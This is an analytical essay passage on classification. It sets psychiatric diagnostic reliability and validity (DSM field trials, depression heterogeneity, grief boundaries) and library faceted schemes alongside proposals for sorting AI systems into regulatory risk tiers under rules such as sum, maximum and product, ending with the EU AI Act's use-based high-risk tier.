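Samples were large enough to estimate kappa for 23 diagnoses. Five had values of 0.60 to 0.79, which the researchers called very good, and nine had values of 0.40 to 0.59, which they called good. Six were "questionable", at 0.20 to 0.39, and three were unacceptable. Some of the results were:

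| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Kappa at each centre |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Mixed anxiety and depression (adults) | about 0 | 0.19, −0.04 |

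Major depression is among the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, but clinicians agreed poorly on it. At the Houston centre, where kappa was 0.25, about 36% of patients received the diagnosis. These figures imply that two clinicians agreed on about 65 patients in 100, against 54 expected by chance. When one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did so only about half the time. The criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the result. Agreement isn't always high in the rest of medicine either, and doctors who judge anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid reach kappas between 0.36 and 0.60. But a regulator would find it hard to defend a class that two inspectors assign as inconsistently as these clinicians diagnosed depression.

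Regier and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients who have several disorders at once. One clinician may record depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress, while another decides that post-traumatic stress accounts for all of the same patient's symptoms. They then agree on post-traumatic stress but not on the other diagnoses. This can happen even if both have read every criterion correctly, because the criteria don't settle which diagnosis should account for a shared symptom.

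Using identical criteria, clinicians at the Mayo Clinic reached a reliability of 0.73 for bipolar I disorder, while those in San Antonio reached 0.27. Reliability therefore depends on who applies the criteria and on the mix of cases, as well as on the wording, so a class of AI systems that works well for one national authority could work badly for another.

### 227 ways to be depressed

High agreement would not have shown that depressed patients are alike. The DSM defines a major depressive episode as at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including either depressed mood or loss of interest and pleasure. Of the 256 ways to choose five or more symptoms out of nine, 29 include neither of those two, so 227 combinations qualify.

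That count treats compound symptoms as single ones. The DSM's sleep item covers both insomnia and sleeping too much, and its appetite item covers both loss and gain. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) counts up to 10,377 combinations once the compounds are split, and cites a study that found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients. Two people with the diagnosis need not share a symptom. Any two sets of five items out of nine must overlap in at least one, but that item can be sleep, with one patient lying awake and the other sleeping twelve hours.

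The DSM added specifiers to try to deal with this. These are labels for supposedly more uniform subgroups. The melancholic specifier, for example, requires loss of pleasure or an unreactive mood, plus three symptoms from a list. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues tested it on 2,496 depressed patients from a large American treatment trial. The 1,053 melancholic patients had 646 different symptom profiles, or 0.61 per patient, compared with 0.62 for the others. The narrower class was no more uniform than the rest, partly because patients can meet each added list with different combinations of symptoms.

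Symptoms may differ while the illness and the best treatment stay the same, as in many infections, but some of the differences in depression matter to treatment. According to the editorial on the field trials, patients with severe symptoms respond more specifically to drugs, and anxiety alongside depression markedly weakens the effect of antidepressants. The DSM criteria capture neither distinction well. A legal tier for products that meet any five of nine criteria would have the same weakness, because inspectors might agree perfectly on the count and still apply the same duties to products with very different dangers.

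### Valid, useful, or both

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, argue that psychiatrists had been using "valid" to mean little more than "useful". Under the strict test they propose, a diagnosis based on symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from its neighbours and from normal health, meaning that few people fall in between. If doctors define a disorder by something more basic, such as a gene or a change in tissue, that feature must differ clearly in kind from those of similar conditions. Down's syndrome passes because it depends on an extra chromosome, and people who have only part of that chromosome, or have it only in some cells, are rare compared with those who have it in full.

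This test exposes a weakness in the programme of Robins and Guze, who treated a higher rate of a disorder among patients' close relatives as strong evidence that it was a real illness. Kendell and Jablensky point out that relatives would also have higher rates if symptoms varied continuously, just as height varies continuously and tall parents tend to have tall children. When they wrote, most searches for a gap between related syndromes, or between depression and normality, had failed. But they add that researchers had mostly not done the right studies, so the absence of gaps had not been proven either.

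Unlike validity, utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using the category. Kendell and Jablensky say a diagnosis has utility if it gives non-trivial information about the likely course of an illness or its response to treatment, or if it yields testable claims about causes. A diagnosis of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Several definitions of one disorder can also be useful. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well, largely because it requires some chronicity, whereas a broader definition works better for geneticists looking for inherited risk.

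Kendell and Jablensky's strict standard, which requires a gap between categories, would be wrong for regulators. Blood pressure varies smoothly, with no gap between normal and high, yet a diagnosis of hypertension helps doctors prevent strokes. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, used "validity" more loosely, to mean the useful information a category provides beyond its own definition. That sense suits risk classes better because it allows degrees of validity and doesn't require a gap between high-risk and low-risk products. Kendell and Jablensky are still right to insist on naming the user, since "useful" has no clear meaning until somebody says which decision the class is supposed to improve.

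They also warn about reification. Once a category is in an official list with a precise definition, people start to treat it as a thing that explains its members. A clinician may say that a patient is sad because of depression, although "depression" here only names the sadness and the symptoms that go with it. Officials can make the same mistake if they argue that a product must be dangerous because it is classed as high-risk, when it is in that class only because a legislature listed its use.

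The philosopher and psychologist Peter Zachar develops this pragmatic attitude into a theory. He calls psychiatric categories "practical kinds", which people create for particular goals and judge by how well they serve those goals. In *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification*, Zachar (2002) argues that there is more than one legitimate way to classify the world, but he rejects "whatever-goes relativism". A category has to reflect patterns that exist, and one that predicts nothing is not useful to anyone.

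A practical kind can work without anyone knowing why. Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) note in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* that the practical model does not require the members of a diagnosis to share a causal process. They think psychiatrists who want to link disorders to causes need something closer to Boyd's clusters, which a mechanism holds together. Zachar co-wrote the paper, so he evidently accepts the limitation.

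### Two boundaries that moved

From 1980 until 2013, the DSM exempted some grieving people from a diagnosis of depression. Under DSM-IV, symptoms that began within two months of a loved one's death did not count as major depression unless they were severely disabling or included certain features. Iglewicz, Seay and colleagues (2013), in *The removal of the bereavement exclusion in the DSM-5*, point out that no other life event had this effect. Someone with the same symptoms after a divorce or losing a job could be diagnosed with depression. According to *Grief, depression, and the DSM-5*, every side in the later debate agreed that this was inconsistent.

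The two sides disagreed about whether to treat like cases alike by exempting people from a diagnosis of depression after every kind of loss or by exempting nobody. The DSM-5 revisers chose to exempt nobody. *Grief and Major Depression* sets out the arguments. Supporters of the change were willing to let some mourners be stigmatized by a psychiatric label because others would get treatment and some suicides might be prevented. Opponents cited evidence that depression after a bereavement differs from other depression. The psychiatrist Ronald Pies, who took part in the debate, stresses that the new rule does not turn grief into a disorder and only stops a bereavement from ruling out a diagnosis for someone who meets all the criteria.

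Research alone could not settle whether to keep the bereavement exclusion. Zachar, First and Kendler (2017), in *The Bereavement Exclusion Debate in the DSM-5*, describe disputes over which studies were relevant and over where normal suffering ends. Somebody had to decide whether it is worse to diagnose a healthy mourner with depression or to miss a depressed one, and knowing more about depression does not answer that.

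The boundary between grief and illness came up again in 2022, when a revision of the DSM-5 text added prolonged grief disorder, for grief that remains disabling at least a year after the death. ICD-11, the current international classification, sets the minimum at six months. Aftab writes that the DSM's committee reportedly chose twelve months to avoid a public backlash, although research supported a shorter period. *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* describes a substantial body of evidence for the category itself, from several research groups. So a category can be well supported by evidence even when its cut-off is chosen more to avoid public criticism.

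The second change, in DSM-5, merged three DSM-IV diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder, with ratings of severity. The three were autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder (reserved for people without a marked delay in language), and a residual category for people who fitted neither. Clinicians no longer had to choose among these labels for a child, so they could no longer disagree about which one applied.

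The field trials tested the merged diagnosis and found a kappa of 0.69. That is high, but the researchers didn't test the three old labels alongside it, so the trials don't show how much of the agreement came from merging them. Regier and colleagues also found that 23% of patients at one centre qualified under the old labels and 24% under the new one. At Stanford the share fell from 26% to 19%, mostly because patients moved into another new diagnosis, social communication disorder, which covers people who have trouble with social communication but not the fixed interests and repetitive movements of autism. With both diagnoses combined, Stanford's share was 24%. The centres saw only children aged six and over, so the trials didn't test the diagnosis at the younger ages when many parents first seek one.

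When DSM-5 merged Asperger's and related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder, the revisers also rewrote the criteria, which moved the outer boundary of the group. People who already had one of the old diagnoses could have lost access to services that depended on it, so the revisers added a note that anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis from the group should receive the new one. Many people had also come to identify with the word "Asperger's" and went on using it, much as Hacking's account of interactive kinds would lead one to expect.

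### Dimensions instead of categories

If symptoms vary continuously, it seems natural to measure them and drop the categories. One of psychiatry's two main proposals of this type is the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which the US National Institute of Mental Health started around 2010. Researchers who use it study functions such as memory or the response to threat, at every level from genes to patients' own reports, and ignore existing diagnostic boundaries. RDoC grew out of the realisation that the traditional disorders were broad and did not match particular biological or behavioural systems. The psychologist Bruce Cuthbert, who has long been involved in the project, writes that the institute did not set it up as a trial run for a new diagnostic system.

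The second proposal, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), comes from statistics. Its researchers group symptoms that occur together into factors, then group the factors into broader spectra. For example, the "distress" and "fear" factors both belong to the internalizing spectrum. Aftab credits HiTOP with better stability than the DSM and stronger links to outside evidence, at least for the broad spectra. He also separates three meanings of "dimension" that people tend to confuse. In the weakest sense, a dimension is a sum of symptoms. A stronger sense requires the items to cohere statistically, and the strongest also requires them to be distinct from neighbouring dimensions. HiTOP aims for the strongest sense, while most severity scores meet only the weakest.

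The field trials also included dimensional ratings by patients and parents. Adults who rated their own depression twice, and parents who rated their children twice, agreed with their earlier ratings at above 0.6 on a statistic similar to kappa. This is not directly comparable with the 0.28 for clinicians, because one person answering the same questions twice has an easier task than two clinicians forming separate judgments.

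Clinics have kept categories anyway, mainly because most of their decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to prescribe a drug or admit a patient. To base such a decision on a severity score, someone has to set a cut-off, which creates a category again. DSM-5 combines severity and categories for alcohol use disorder, with one list of eleven symptoms and cut-offs at two, four and six for mild, moderate and severe. ICD-11 goes further for personality disorders, replacing most of the old separate types with a single diagnosis graded by severity, but clinicians still record the grade as mild, moderate or severe.

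Old labels also persist because decades of research on outcomes and treatments refer to them. Kendell and Jablensky attribute much of a label's usefulness to this knowledge. Drug trials make labels even harder to change. According to a 2026 column in Psychiatric Times, once researchers have tested a medicine for a particular DSM diagnosis, the medicine remains tied to it even if a later edition drops the diagnosis.

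### The next edition

On 28 January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the manual's future. They come from a committee that its board set up in 2024. The announcement, *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), proposes an assessment in four parts:

- the patient's circumstances, including income, physical illness and everyday functioning
- biomarkers and other biological factors
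- diagnoses, which can be broad or specific
- symptoms, such as anxiety, that occur across many disorders

The diagnosis therefore stays categorical, with dimensions recorded alongside it. A clinician who knows little about a new patient could record only "psychosis" and add a specific diagnosis later. The biological part will be nearly empty at first, because no biomarker is yet accurate enough for routine use except in Alzheimer's disease.

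Aftab reports that the committee accepts that DSM categories are not natural kinds and takes a pragmatic position because clinicians can't wait for someone to find the true boundaries. It keeps categories because clinicians must choose between a limited number of options, though it concedes that only a minority of patients fit the textbook form of one disorder. It also wants to replace occasional big revisions with regular updates to an online manual. By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) reported that the next edition would be called the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reported in January that there was no strict timetable.

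*Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) argues that adding biomarkers and social context to the manual would not show whether its diagnoses are valid. It calls for a return to the approach used before DSM-III, in which symptoms, genetics, the course of illness and biological markers all had to support the same diagnosis. Aftab would keep the categories but have the manual indicate how much evidence supports each one, since schizophrenia and some recent additions now look equally well established. He also wants it to explain each threshold. Spitzer reportedly said of the five symptoms needed for depression that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

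### What carries over to law

A regulator could copy the field trials almost directly. Before a class takes effect, ordinary inspectors from several authorities would independently classify the same set of real products, including ones that are hard to classify. The regulator would then publish a kappa for each class and each authority. A trial in which the drafters sorted clear-cut examples would resemble the DSM-IV trials and would probably make the scheme look more reliable than it is.

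Aftab's suggestions apply just as easily to AI regulation. An annex of high-risk uses could state what evidence led to each entry's inclusion and how strong that evidence is, and give the reason for any number it contains. A statute can include these explanations, and they would make revision easier by showing which entries were guesses.

A diagnosis, though, guides the care of one person, and the clinician can revise it next week. The checklists of Robins and Guze's time even had an "undiagnosed" category for patients whose illness was not yet clear. Low reliability does limited damage if clinicians keep reassessing the patient. A legal class imposes costs on a firm, which can contest it in court and needs to know its class before spending money on compliance. If two authorities classify identical products differently, one seller pays to meet duties that its competitor avoids. Regulators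 therefore have reason to demand higher reliability than psychiatrists do, and to accept a cruder criterion to get it.

Firms may well want the wrong class, too, whereas most patients want the right diagnosis and have no reason to arrange their symptoms to fall one short of the required five. Psychiatry comes closest to this problem when payment depends on the diagnosis, as when hospitals choose codes that pay more. The DSM trials are therefore good evidence on whether assessors agree, but weak evidence on whether a class will remain useful once firms react to it.

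Legislators are better placed than psychiatrists to decide which kind of classification error is worse. The argument over grief depended on that judgment, and an association of doctors has no special authority to make it for everyone else. A parliament does, provided it admits that it is weighing errors and doesn't present the result as a technical finding.

AI products are also easier to examine than patients, who can't be tested twice under identical conditions. An inspector can run the same thousand CVs through a ranking tool twice, or change only the applicants' names and see whether the order changes. But AI products are harder to follow over time. Robins and Guze could learn from patients' later lives because the illness was still the same years afterwards. By the time anyone knows how applicants fared under a CV-ranking tool, its maker may have replaced the model inside it several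 times.

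## Can several separate dimensions replace a single scale of tiers?

Psychiatrists have mostly kept their categories and recorded dimensions alongside them. Some librarians have gone further, using a scheme introduced in 1933 that has no complete list of subjects. The librarian describes each book on several separate dimensions and combines the descriptions to form its class. An AI regulator could likewise describe a system by its capability, autonomy and other relevant properties instead of placing it on a single scale from low to high risk.

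A description of an AI system along several dimensions holds more information than a tier, but it doesn't specify a firm's duties. To set those duties, someone has to decide how to weigh a high value on one dimension against a low value on another.

### Lists and facets

An enumerated classification lists ready-made classes, and the classifier picks the one that fits. INFLIBNET's *Species of bibliographic classifications*, an Indian course text, gives the 45-volume Library of Congress Classification as a pure example. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a short enumerated scheme.

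S. R. Ranganathan, a mathematician who became librarian of Madras University, disliked how books that combine subjects were classified. Satija (2017), in *Colon Classification (CC)*, gives the example of a book on the anatomy of flowering plants. In the Dewey Decimal Classification it fits under both plant anatomy and the botany of flowering plants, so two competent librarians could shelve copies in different places. In 1924 Ranganathan watched a salesman in a London department store build different toys from one Meccano construction kit, and he decided to build class numbers the same way, from a stock of simple concepts. He published the result in 1933 as the Colon Classification. By 1952 he had reduced its dimensions, which librarians call facets, to five.

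Take a book on research in India in the 1950s into treating tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays. With an enumerated scheme, the librarian might find one class for tuberculosis and another for X-ray therapy, and would have to pick one. With the Colon Classification, the librarian chooses the main class, medicine, and then fills in the facets:

| Facet | What it covers | In this book |
|---|---|---|
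| Personality | the main thing the subject is about | the lungs |
| Matter | materials and properties | tuberculosis; X-rays |
| Energy | processes and activities | treatment; research |
| Space | places | India |
| Time | periods | the 1950s |

Each entry has a code, and punctuation marks show which facet the code belongs to. The full class number is L,45;421:6;253:f.44'N5. Matter and energy appear twice because the scheme lets facets recur. The scheme's designers did not need to anticipate this book for it to be classified.

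The drawback of this flexibility is that the librarian makes many small decisions instead of one. In the early editions, the colon was the only separator, and librarians had to add one for each empty facet. "Libraries in the twentieth century" was written as 2::::N, and an extra colon could put a book on the wrong shelf.

### What makes a good facet

Hjørland's *Facet analysis* quotes the librarian B. C. Vickery, who wanted facets to be mutually exclusive and "each derived from single characteristic of division". In practice, all the values of a facet should answer the same question. "Medical", "autonomous" and "large" can't be values of one facet for AI systems, since a single system can be all three.

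A facet should also be exhaustive, so that every item has a value on it. This is harder with AI than with books, because an assessor often doesn't know the value. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, into five tiers of autonomy and adds an "unprofiled" status for those that nobody has assessed. A bank with an unprofiled agent has to fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

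Facets should also be independent, so that an item's value on one doesn't settle its value on another. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, accept that the dimensions they propose for AI are separable in theory but often correlated in practice. The correlation can be strong. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score a company's AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and give typical scores for seven types of agent. For all seven types, the score for how many systems an agent can reach equals the score for the paths by which data can leave it. The scores for action authority and reversibility also match throughout, as do those for decision scope and "aggregation risk", the harm that comes from accumulating data. Real agents might break these patterns, but the published scores form only nine distinct columns, so adding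 up all twelve counts three things twice.

### Describing AI systems by their facets

The OECD's 2022 framework describes AI systems without ranking them. Its five groups of questions cover the people and environment affected, the economic context, the data, the model, and the task and output.

Ranganathan hoped that a faceted scheme would hardly ever need revising, because new subjects would be new combinations of old concepts. Satija writes that history has proved this wrong for every classification. One reason, which Hjørland draws from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, is that new theories can introduce concepts that can't be built from old ones. There is already a small example in AI. A 2020 test of nine characteristics from a draft of the OECD framework had no question about whether a system directs other AI agents. By 2026, Liu and colleagues had given this its own dimension. Faceted schemes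 may absorb new products better than lists do, but someone still has to notice when a facet is missing.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment goes a step further than the OECD by combining the answers into a single score. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken 2021) describes it as a questionnaire that determines the impact level of an automated decision system and gives matching guidance. Federal departments complete it before they use such a system. The answers earn points, and the total puts the system in one of four levels, with heavier requirements at each. Departments that score well on precautions have their total reduced. Canadian officials chose to roughly add up the answers, so many mildly worrying answers can outweigh one alarming answer.

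Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four facets, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings. Goal complexity concerns how far an agent can break a hard aim into steps, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They profile four systems:

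| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles are more useful than a single number because the facets call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for an agent with little autonomy, and continuous monitoring with a way to override it for one with a lot. An agent's efficacy affects how much safety testing it needs before it acts in the physical world. High goal complexity makes it harder for people to check whether the agent is doing what they asked. Generality helps to determine whether a regulator for one sector is enough.

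A regulator could attach each duty to a single facet and never compute an overall tier. This works for monitoring, but some decisions concern the whole system. An authority either approves a product for sale or doesn't, and an inspectorate with forty staff has to choose which products to examine first. Attaching each duty to one facet is also a choice about how to combine facets, because a high value on another facet then never triggers that duty.

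Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a model's profile can also change greatly once a developer gives it tools or memory. Engin and Hand see this as the main reason to start from dimensions. They would measure systems continually on decision authority, autonomy and accountability, then adjust the thresholds as evidence comes in, much as lenders change the credit score they require when the economy changes. They keep categories, as psychiatrists do, but concede that thresholds which move too often leave firms uncertain about their obligations. Moving a threshold is harder for a regulator than for a lender, because it can put new duties on products that firms have already built, while a lender changes only its own lending.

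### From a profile to a tier

Some pairs of profiles can be ranked without judgement. Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four facets, so if higher scores mean more risk, any sensible rule ranks it at least as high. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on everything else, and the table alone doesn't determine which of them should face heavier duties.

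Suppose a regulator scores AI systems from 1 to 3 on four facets: capability, autonomy, stakes (how bad an error would be for the person affected) and reach (how many people the system affects). This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible profiles and 3,240 pairs of different profiles. In 1,215 of those pairs, one profile is at least as high as the other on every facet, so the two can be ranked directly. In the other 2,025, or 62.5 per cent, each profile is higher on at least one facet, so ranking them requires a rule for combining the scores.

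Consider an email summariser that runs on a very strong model, with scores of 3 for capability, 1 for autonomy, 1 for stakes and 2 for reach. A customer-service bot runs on a middling model, can issue small refunds by itself, and scores 2 on everything. Four simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Email summariser (3, 1, 1, 2) | Customer-service bot (2, 2, 2, 2) | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
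| Add the scores | 7 | 8 | bot |
| Take the highest score | 3 | 2 | summariser |
| Multiply the scores | 6 | 16 | bot |
| Add the scores, but count each 3 as 5 | 9 | 8 | summariser |

A regulator who adds the scores assumes that the facets can compensate for one another, so that one step less autonomy offsets one step more stakes. This is a strong assumption if the highest level of stakes means "someone could die". The regulator also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, although the scores only put the values in order. The last row of the table keeps the order but changes the spacing, and the ranking flips. Nineteen different profiles add up to 8, including those with two 3s and two 1s, and adding the scores puts them all in the same tier.

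Taking the maximum avoids the spacing problem, because any numbers in the same order give the same answer. But anyone who uses it has decided that a 3 on one facet is as serious as a 3 on any other, and that low scores elsewhere can't make up for it. They have also decided that moderate risks don't accumulate, since a system with four 2s ends up in the same tier as one with a single 2 and three 1s. The maximum also puts most profiles in the top tier. Of the 81, one has no score above 1, 15 have a highest score of 2, and 65 contain a 3. Real products won't spread evenly over the 81, but each added facet gives every product another chance to reach the top tier.

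Multiplying the scores fits the idea that harm requires several conditions at once. A system with no power to act can't do much damage however high the stakes, so a very low score on one dimension keeps the product low. This is reasonable only if the low score is reliable. If assessors record low autonomy because a human approves each action, but the human approves everything without reading it, the product will be far too low.

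The summariser is a difficult case partly because the assessor gave it the underlying model's capability score of 3. The finished product only summarises, and if nobody can prompt it to do anything else, its own capability score is perhaps 1. It then scores no higher than the bot on any facet, so no combination rule would rank it higher. Some disputes about combination rules are actually about whether to classify the model or the system.

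A legislature could also assign a tier to each of the 81 profiles by hand, without arithmetic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a small table of this kind to set an agent's efficacy level from its degree of control and its type of environment. Their table almost follows a sum rule. Except for systems that only observe, each step up in control and each step from simulated to physical surroundings adds one level. An agent with complete control of a simulated world therefore gets the same level, 3, as one with slight control over physical objects. They describe these values as initial guidance that needs adjusting.

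### Combination rules proposed in 2026

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explicitly uses the maximum rule, which gives a system the highest tier that any axis indicates. The tiers set who can access a system and how, from anonymous downloads for teaching tools to recorded access by vetted organisations. The axes are capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in the field concerned, and declared purpose together with demonstrated safety. Under this rule, a developer can't lower the tier of a very capable system by labelling it educational.

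Liu and colleagues also use the maximum score, because they believe that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, which an average would hide. Their scores for decision support systems average 1.42, below their 1.5 boundary for the middle tier. But some of these systems handle regulated medical or financial data, which scores 3, so the whole type goes to the top tier. They expect the objection that this is too strict, and reply that early attention to dangerous features leads to products that last longer.

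They also say that the average helps to separate their low and medium tiers, but under their own definitions it makes no difference. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension is low-risk, and a single score of 2 rules out the lowest tier whatever the average. Apart from a separate check on autonomy, the highest score decides the tier. None of their seven types of agent reaches the lowest tier, not even a tool that only suggests the next line of code. This is likely, since 99 per cent of the possible profiles on twelve dimensions contain at least one 3.

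*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) takes a weighted average of four dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3: autonomy, reversibility, "blast radius" (how far the damage from an error spreads) and how fast the agent's own policy changes. Extra controls are mandatory if the average is 2.5 or more, but each institution picks its own weights. Suppose an agent scores 3 on reversibility, because its actions are irreversible, and 2 on the other dimensions. With equal weights its average is 2.25, so the extra controls are not mandatory. At a bank that gives reversibility 60 per cent of the weight, the average is 2.6 and they are. Two banks can therefore agree on every fact about an agent and still apply different controls. That may be acceptable for internal risk management, but a law that allowed it would treat like cases differently.

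*Recursive Governance* (2026) combines multiplication and addition in its score, 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access, where impact goes up to 10, autonomy up to 5 and tool access up to 20. The middle tier begins at 15.2 and the heaviest at 28.5. Tool access can add at most 8 points, so, as the paper notes, a wide range of tools alone can never lift an agent out of the lightest tier. An agent with the greatest possible impact, access to every tool and an autonomy score of 1 also stays in the lightest tier, with 6 + 8 = 14 points, so adopting this formula means trusting human supervision almost completely.

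All of these rules depend on higher scores meaning more risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests, however, that a well-designed agent in the most autonomous tier, with tested behaviour for stopping safely, may be safer than one in the tier below that relies on an unreliable human to step in. If that is right, autonomy alone is a poor facet to include in a sum or maximum, because its effect on risk depends on the safeguards in place.

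### Do assessors agree on the facets?

Aiken reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested this in 2020 with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Only 13 per cent called themselves highly familiar with AI. Each person used one framework to classify three to five systems from short descriptions. The systems included a ship-based missile defence system, a credit scorer and a tool that spots icebergs in satellite images. The researchers assigned the frameworks at random within each of two survey rounds and collected 1,831 classifications in all.

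| Framework | What respondents rated | Labels for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | autonomy and impact | high, medium, low, none |
| B | autonomy and impact | significant, some, minimal |
| C | autonomy and impact | action, decision, perception |
| D | nine characteristics, including autonomy and impact | high, medium, low, none |

The researchers called a rating consistent if at least 65 per cent of respondents chose the same level for a system, and accurate if at least 65 per cent chose the level that a small group of experts had settled on. They picked 65 per cent so they could be confident that a majority agreed, even allowing for sampling error.

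With Framework C, 44 per cent of the ratings were consistent, compared with 51 per cent for the nine characteristics of Framework D, which include easy questions such as which industry uses the system. On autonomy and impact alone, the figures were almost the same, at 44 per cent for C and 43 per cent for D, so using nine dimensions did not improve agreement on those two or evidently harm it.

Respondents did much worse with D's technical questions. Their answers about how the model had acquired its abilities were consistent and accurate for only one of seven systems, and their answers about data structure were no better than random for three systems. Such facts are often not public, so more intelligent respondents might not have done better.

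In every framework, people agreed more about impact than about autonomy. With C, they agreed on impact for five of eight systems and on autonomy for two. With D, they agreed on the autonomy of only one system, a tool that predicts drug interactions, which 76 per cent rated medium and the experts had rated low. The share of pairs of respondents who gave the same answer ranged from 94 per cent for the impact of the missile defence system to 28 per cent for the autonomy of a search-and-rescue tool and of a tool that rates the quality of face images. Random guessing among four levels would produce 25 per cent agreement. The low agreement on autonomy is a problem for the schemes of 2026, nearly all of which rely on it.

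Aiken concludes that descriptive labels helped. "Action" means that the system acts without a human, "decision" that it recommends and a human acts, and "perception" that it only flags information for a human to evaluate. The evidence for the labels is weaker than the conclusion implies, because Framework C also had shorter definitions than A and no "none" level. B shared both changes but kept vague labels. At the 65 per cent criterion, the gain on autonomy was slight. At a criterion of more than 50 per cent, agreement on autonomy in both B and C was more than double that in A. Aiken also reports that C's overall lead came mostly from impact, which had the same labels in all three short frameworks. The evidence for a summary table of the levels is clearer, because only the table varied within Framework A, and respondents who had it were significantly more accurate.

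A survey of lay people can show whether they understand a definition and what they assume. Respondents were reluctant to call any AI system non-critical, for example, and 64 per cent thought the face-quality tool posed a fundamental risk to human rights, though developers used it only to check their images. The survey can't show how closely trained inspectors would agree. Inspectors would have documents, colleagues to ask and more time than the respondents, who took about eleven minutes for the whole survey. Their task would be harder in one way, because they would have to find out the facts for themselves, whereas everyone in the experiment read the same description. Eleven US officials also gave answers, and they were right on 58 per cent of ratings, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Like the public, they agreed more about impact than about autonomy, but 11 people are too few for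 a firm conclusion.

A public consultation on the OECD draft in June 2021 produced more than 160 additional classifications. CSET staff also began coding systems from news reports of AI incidents and had finished more than 100 by that November. The newer schemes for agents would benefit from the same kind of test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that results may vary between users.

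How much disagreement on facets matters depends on the combination rule. If two assessors agree on each of four facets 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on the whole profile only 41 per cent of the time. If they add the scores, a one-point difference changes the tier only near a cut-off. Under the maximum rule, most differences have no effect, but a single disputed 3 can determine the tier.

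This seems to have happened in the illustrative scores for transaction agents, which make purchases and payments. Liu and colleagues give them 1 for action authority, a score their scale defines as read-only or advisory, while 3 means "full transaction execution authority". By that wording, an agent that completes payments on its own belongs in the top tier, but they put it in the middle one.

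## What does classifying AI by its use get right and wrong?

A regulator who sorts AI systems by use relies mostly on one facet, the job a system does, and so avoids much of the scoring and weighing that a full profile requires. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious law of this kind. Its high-risk tier, defined in Article 6, depends almost entirely on what providers build their systems for.

### Why the job matters

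Suppose the same language model summarises a user's email and ranks job applicants. If the summary omits something, the user can open the email. If the model ranks a good applicant at the bottom, the recruiter never reads the CV that would reveal the mistake, and the applicant never learns why they weren't interviewed. Even if the model errs equally often in both jobs, the harm differs because who suffers from an error, whether anybody notices it and whether anybody can correct it all depend on the use.

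Knowing the use also helps legislators choose duties. They can require the provider of a hiring tool to test it on the groups that discrimination law protects, whereas a duty to test "AI" in general would leave firms guessing what to look for. A recruitment rule written with keyword-matching software in mind also covers a language model that does the same job. Inspectors can check the use before the tool has rejected any applicants.

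A use-based class can also put duties on the organisation that deals with the people affected. Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and to update the assessment when relevant facts change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to rank CVs therefore has to do the assessment, while a supermarket chain with the same tool does not. The applicants run much the same risk in both cases, though drafters could reply that fundamental rights bind public bodies first of all.

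### Two routes into the high-risk tier

A system can become high-risk under Article 6 because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

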